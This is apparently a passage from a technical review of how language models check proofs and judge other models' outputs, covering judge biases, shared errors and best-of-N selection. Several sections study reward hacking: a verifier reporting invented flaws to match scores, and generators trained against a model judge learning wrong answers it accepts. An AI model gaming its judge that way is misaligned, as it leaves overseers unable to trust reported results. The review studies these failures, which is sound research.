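The models also repeated earlier drafts word for word in 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task. On selected length tasks where Llama and GLM had started repeating themselves, deleting the earlier conversation but keeping the latest draft and its feedback raised the chance of a new draft at the next step by 42 points for Llama and 49 for GLM. Final success rose by only 11 and 5 points. On other tasks and models, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse.

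### Proofs checked by language models

The International Mathematical Olympiad requires full proofs, so checking a final answer isn't enough. Many systems have a language model read each proof and report its faults. These systems get no outside information, and their success depends on how well the model can check proofs.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) have a model write a proof and then improve it in a second call, because one call often runs out of reasoning tokens. A verifier call lists critical errors and gaps in justification, and the model revises the proof to address them. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025. When each model instead chose the best of 32 direct solutions, the models scored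 21% to 38%. The comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, since the pipeline also has different prompts and a second budget of reasoning tokens.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier whose reward at first depended on matching mathematicians' scores. The verifier could match those scores while reporting flaws that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the reported flaws were real, and multiplied the verifier's original reward by one based on this check. The quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy, although the meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings.

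The proof writer also learned to assess its own proofs, because without this training it tended to rate them as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then uses the reports from these checks to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 checks. It solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90.

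*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system uses three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general model, one fine-tuned on example proofs and checks, and one trained by reinforcement learning. The last two each check every proof eight times, and the search stops only if all 16 verdicts are favourable.

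The researchers tested this rule on 300 difficult proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models to decide which were correct.

| Verifiers and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
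| Both trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it at the end. Rejecting 81% of the right proofs therefore does less harm than accepting a wrong one, which ends the search. The two trained versions work well together because each catches errors that the other misses.

Revision seems to add more than extra attempts do. On 30 practice problems, the reinforcement-learning version working alone had accepted proofs for 7 problems after the first round and 12 after 128 revisions per problem. In a separate test with a looser acceptance rule, 128 more fresh attempts per problem raised the count only from 13 to 14.

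The checkers can still miss the same errors. The system never accepted a proof for Problem 3 or Problem 6. The official graders gave its submissions for these problems one point each, but its own verifiers and the outside jury both rated them higher.

*QED* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs for research problems and that experts confirmed all 17. That is encouraging, but if accepted proofs were wrong 10% of the time, there would still be about a 17% chance that all 17 were correct.

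### Proofs checked by Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. *Magenta* (Leang, Li et al., 2026) uses it to guide revision. One model solves the problem in ordinary language, another translates the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement, and a third writes the proof. If Lean rejects the proof, a judge decides whether the error is in the mathematics or the Lean code. For a coding error, the system writes a new proof of the same statement. For a mathematical error, it returns the problem to the solver with Lean's error message. On one AIME problem, the solver first got π⁷ and then corrected it to π⁶.

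With a 7-billion-parameter solver, Magenta raised accuracy on 93 contest problems from 74.2% to 100%, and it solved all six problems at IMO 2026.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the question. On the shirt question, a translator might produce the statement 40 + 0.2 × 40 = 48, which is true and easy to prove but doesn't involve the original price. Magenta therefore has a language model compare each statement with the problem before the proof begins. When Leang and colleagues removed this check on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, five of the system's 11 verified proofs had wrong answers. With the check, the system produced 19 verified proofs, all with the right answer.

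Leang and colleagues also replaced revision with fresh proofs that ignored Lean's error messages. Fresh proofs solved 29 problems on AIME 2026, compared with 30 for revision. On IMO 2026, they solved one problem, with eight to 16 attempts per problem, compared with six for revision. Feedback should matter most on problems where the chance of success is close to zero, because fresh attempts rarely help there. But on the AIME problem that fresh proofs missed, the solver's first answer was wrong, and new proofs could not change it. Some of revision's advantage on IMO problems may therefore come from being allowed to change the answer, regardless of what the error messages contained.

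Translating research mathematics into Lean remains difficult. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that faithfully formalized about 57% to 62% of the tasks in a theoretical computer science benchmark. The system also completed the formal verification of three previously unresolved tasks from OpenAI's October 2026 collection, and sometimes found a simpler proof.

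## How model judges are biased and exploited

A judge without tests or an answer key has only the question and the candidates' text to go on. Its verdict can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which candidate comes first or how familiar the writing is. These biases can build up in a pipeline, because sampling more candidates or training a generator on the verdicts favours whatever the judge overrates.

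### Position

A judge that reads two answers in one prompt may favour one because of its position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured this position bias in 21 judges, using 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a judge with no bias would pick the first answer half the time. The table shows how far above or below 50% some of the judges were.

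| Judge | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 points |

Stronger models tended to be less biased, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, and these models might do better with it on.

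This measure of overall bias is zero if a judge wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in just as many others. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often a verdict changed when the answers were swapped. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test whose labels record which answer is correct. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder test.

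According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. That makes sense, since order can decide the verdict when little else separates them. The leading candidates in a pipeline are usually this close, since they often come from the same model.

Repeating the same comparison doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen3 8B, the most biased judge in the table, was also the most consistent when it judged the same pairs again in the same order.

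The direction of position bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 273 pairs, and whichever came first for only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose bias was small on MT-Bench, picked the second in both orders for 794 pairs and the first for one. A developer therefore has to measure position bias with the prompt and the kind of candidates the pipeline will use.

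Judging each pair in both orders and calling conflicting verdicts a tie removes the advantage of position, but it doesn't show which of the tied answers is better. At GPT-4o mini's rate of conflicting verdicts on JudgeBench, more than a third of comparisons would end in such ties. The survey also describes an option for developers who can train the judge, which is to reward it for giving the same verdict in both orders as well as the right one.

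### Length and confident style

Judges may also favour long answers. This isn't always a mistake, because complete answers are often longer. A fair test for length bias therefore has to adjust for quality or compare answers of equal quality.

Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller concern since 2023, at least with their prompt.

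The figures are surprisingly small. With about 2,400 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative. Even an unbiased judge should prefer the longer answer somewhat more often if longer answers tend to be more complete. The measure may be missing something, so it is too early to stop checking for length bias.

Persuasive writing is harder to adjust for than length. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites earlier findings that people and preference models sometimes choose a convincingly written answer over a correct one, and that trivial additions to a response can make strong judges wrongly accept it. Telling the judge to disregard style, as Xu and colleagues did, won't help if the judge mistakes fluent reasoning for sound reasoning.

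### A judge's own writing

Judges often rate their own answers above those of other models. The early study *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* had models score summaries. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary of the same article 2.0, Claude's share of the total was 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. A share below 0.5 means that GPT-4 preferred its own summary, but that summary may have been better.

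*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tests self-preference on questions with known answers. The preference is clearly harmful when a judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one. Even then, authorship may not be the reason for the choice. A model that wrongly calculates the price of a shirt as $48 will favour an answer of $48 no matter who wrote it. To isolate self-preference, a test should also show the judge another model's answer with the same mistake.

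More capable judges are also prone to self-preference. Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, reports that stronger models were better judges overall but lost more accuracy on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study in which Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

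Self-preference may partly reflect familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they assign a high probability. A model's own samples usually have low perplexity for it, and those of a closely related model often do too, so hiding the author's name wouldn't be enough to remove the bias. Feng found that changing the wording to disguise the author could make judges more accurate, though some kinds of change did not help.

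Comparing only candidates from the same model is safer, because the judge can't favour one over another for being its own. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged pairs of answers that it had written under different configurations. This doesn't work for a system that mixes models, such as Mixture-of-Agents, where the judge should ideally come from a model family that supplied no candidates.

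Self-preference seems to matter less when a model reviews a specific correction. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write drafts for IFEval. After a program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it, the model accepted or rejected the edit. The models showed little or no extra resistance to corrections of their own drafts. Accepting an edit that fixes a definite fault is probably easier than choosing between two complete answers.

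### Errors that judges share

Errors that fool one model judge tend to fool others, so a wrong answer gets past all three judges on a panel more often than it would if their mistakes were independent.

Suppose half of the wrong answers contain obvious errors, which each judge accepts 10% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which each accepts 90% of the time. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. With independent mistakes, all three would accept 0.5³, or 12.5%. The actual share is

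½ × 0.1³ + ½ × 0.9³ = 36.5%,

because most of the subtle errors get past everyone.

Zhou found this pattern on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the programs, and three judges assessed them without running them. Of the wrong programs, Qwen3-1.7B itself accepted 44.5%, Gemma 3 12B accepted 60.0% and Qwen3-8B accepted 25.7%. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong program 6.9% of the time. They did so 16.4% of the time, about 2.4 times as often.

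Gemma's result shows that a judge from another family isn't necessarily stricter than the generator. Each judge could assess whether a program was neatly structured and seemed to follow the problem, but none had test results. Requiring all three judges to agree let through fewer wrong programs than the best single judge did, but the improvement was much smaller than you would expect from their individual rates.

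### Why a larger pool can make the choice worse

Best-of-N may select the best candidate or the one the judge overrates most. A larger pool is more likely to contain both a very good candidate and a badly overrated one.

Suppose a generator's answers come in three kinds. Correct ones make up 20% and score 8 out of 10. Ordinary wrong answers make up 79% and score 5. The last 1% are wrong but very persuasive, and score 10. The judge reports a correct answer if the pool contains at least one correct candidate and no persuasive wrong one, which has probability

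0.99^N − 0.79^N.

| Candidates | Chance that the judge's choice is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 16 | 83% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

The first samples help because they usually add a correct answer. Later samples mostly add chances of a persuasive wrong answer, even though coverage keeps rising towards 100%. The chosen candidate's average score also rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the judge's scores would see steady improvement.

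In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers more strongly for a small model's score, the score the large model gave them first rose and then fell. Later work found that combining several reward models reduced the problem without eliminating it.

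Newer models have the same weakness. Zhou took 16 programs by Qwen3-1.7B for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems and had the same model choose among them. When the judge saw only one candidate per problem, it accepted about 47% of the programs, and 27% of them all passed the hidden tests. When it chose from 16, it accepted about 88% of the programs it chose, but only 29% of its choices passed.

Another small model, Ministral-3-8B, chose among 16 of its own answers on 30 AIME problems. Its acceptance rate was 35 percentage points higher than the answers' accuracy. This figure is less reliable because about a third of the answers had no readable final result.

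A developer can limit the damage by using smaller pools or by not relying on the top score alone. In the invented example, a pool of 256 contains on average about 51 correct answers and two or three persuasive wrong ones. If the correct candidates agree, a vote among all candidates that score at least 8 would almost certainly return the correct answer. Ji and colleagues' weighted vote uses the same idea. Voting wouldn't work if the persuasive error were more common than the correct answer.

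### The limit set by false passes

A verifier that passes or rejects each candidate has a different limit. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, s the chance that the verifier passes a correct one, and w the chance that it passes a wrong one. Out of all candidates, a share ps are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)w are wrong and pass. Accuracy among the passed candidates is therefore

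ps / (ps + (1 − p)w).

If 10% of candidates are correct, and a verifier passes 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 candidates it passes 90 correct ones and 90 wrong ones. Only half of the candidates it passes are correct.

The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. More samples make it more likely that at least one candidate passes (80% of the time with eight candidates and nearly always with 32), but a randomly chosen passing candidate is still wrong half the time. Sampling until one passes gives the same accuracy.

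The formula is easier to use with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by s/w. Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and s/w is 9, so they become even. Lowering w is therefore much more useful than raising s when correct answers are rare:

| Share of candidates correct | w = 0.3 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 48% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |

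Even if s rose from 0.9 to 1, accuracy in the middle cell would increase only from 50% to 53%.

Two checks with independent mistakes would each multiply the odds that a passing answer is correct by 9, together raising the probability from 10% to 90%. If the second check passes exactly the same wrong answers as the first, it adds nothing. A vote among the passing candidates can also exceed the limit, but only if the wrong answers that pass differ from each other.

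### Training against a judge with no answer key

The formula treats w as fixed. Training a generator to score well with a judge can raise w, because the generator learns which wrong answers the judge accepts.

Zhou's main experiment tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question, then judged them without a reference answer. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. A separate program compared the final answers with the answer key, but neither the judge nor the training had access to the results. Zhou also had the model answer with almost no reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers to exploit.

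After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers on the full test set, up from 71.6%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. By the formula above, about 28% of accepted answers were correct before training and about 21% afterwards, so the judge's acceptance had become almost useless as evidence that an answer was correct.

The new wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before and cleanly presented, with mistakes in the arithmetic, so a length penalty wouldn't have caught them. Training with the answer key as the reward did not inflate the judge's verdicts and slightly raised accuracy. This suggests that the judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, caused the problem.

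Other judges fell for the same answers, although they had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The size of the effect depends on how often the generator is wrong. The judge's pass rate is ps + (1 − p)w, which exceeds true accuracy by

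(1 − p)w − p(1 − s).

This gap can't be more than 1 − p, the share of answers that are wrong. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length, it started at 83.6% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. Developers therefore risk the largest gap on hard problems, where a model judge would otherwise be most useful.

The effect also did not appear in every run. When Gemma was both generator and judge, the judge's pass rate rose in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed flat in all five. The effect was weaker with Llama, which judged its own answers more strictly.

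### Wording, and solving the problem first

The wording of a judge's instructions can affect its verdicts more than the quality of the candidates does. On the LiveCodeBench programs, a strict prompt made Llama 3.1 8B reject every wrong program, but also 90% of the correct ones. A more lenient prompt made it accept 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. If 30% of all the programs are correct, only 31% of those accepted under the lenient prompt are correct.

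The same change affected selection from 16 programs. The table shows the judge's acceptance rate for its chosen programs minus the share that passed the tests, in percentage points.

| Judge | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +52.2 | +63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −10.6 | +72.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9.4 | +15.5 |

A negative figure means that the judge accepted too few programs. A judge that rejected every program would also score below zero, so a negative figure doesn't mean that the judge chose well. Strict wording raises the threshold for acceptance but doesn't necessarily make the judge better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

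Asking the judge to check more carefully did little on GSM8K. Zhou's ordinary prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently. With another version, which added instructions to recompute the answer and reject the candidate when uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers after training. It seems to have followed the candidate instead of working out its own answer.

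False acceptance dropped to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing and accepted the candidate only if the two matched. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. When Zhou trained a generator with rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat.

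Some of this improvement may come from extra computation. In the tests with Gemma's answers, the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could reason for up to 2,048. The set-up is also artificial. The judge solves 93% of the problems, while the candidates are right 20% of the time, so a developer could use the judge's own answers instead.

On the harder programming problems, solving the problem before judging helped only judges that could solve it. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate for its chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate by 37.8 points without this step and by 22.7 points with it. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the excess rose from 58.8 to 63.7 points. Qwen3-14B's excess was 22.5 points, about the same as the 8B model's, so even capable judges still overrated the programs they picked from a large pool.

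### Tuning and grading with similar judges

If a pipeline's ranker and grader are both language models, any bias they share inflates the pipeline's score by an amount that is simple to calculate.

Let q be a candidate's true quality, t its appeal to a taste that both models share, such as a liking for confident prose, and e₁ and e₂ their separate errors:

ranker's score = q + t + e₁

grader's score = q + t + e₂

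Suppose the three parts of the ranker's score (quality, appeal and the ranker's own error) are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. A candidate that the ranker scores 3 points above average will then be, on average, 1 point above average in each. The grader also rewards appeal, so it reports a gain of 2 points, twice the real improvement. Holding back some test questions, as Archon's designers did, doesn't correct this if the same grader marks them.

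Using a judge that had no role in training may not correct the problem either. In another of Zhou's experiments, training rewarded answers that a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all accepted. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%. A Qwen3-14B judge not used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%, while true accuracy was unchanged. A developer who relied on that judge as an independent check would have reported a large improvement.

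The best protection is a grader with different information, such as an answer key, hidden tests or expert reviewers for a sample of the outputs. If only models are available, a second grader from another family can at least show which results depend on the choice of grader. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* re-scored answers to 50 questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that its scores agreed moderately with GPT-5.1's. The ranking of similar configurations changed with the judging method, but the differences between broad groups of configurations remained.

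Developers also need to choose the right data for testing a judge. Of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues compared, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench for agreement with human preferences, corrected for chance. It ranked 20th on JudgeBench, where the judge has to find the correct answer.
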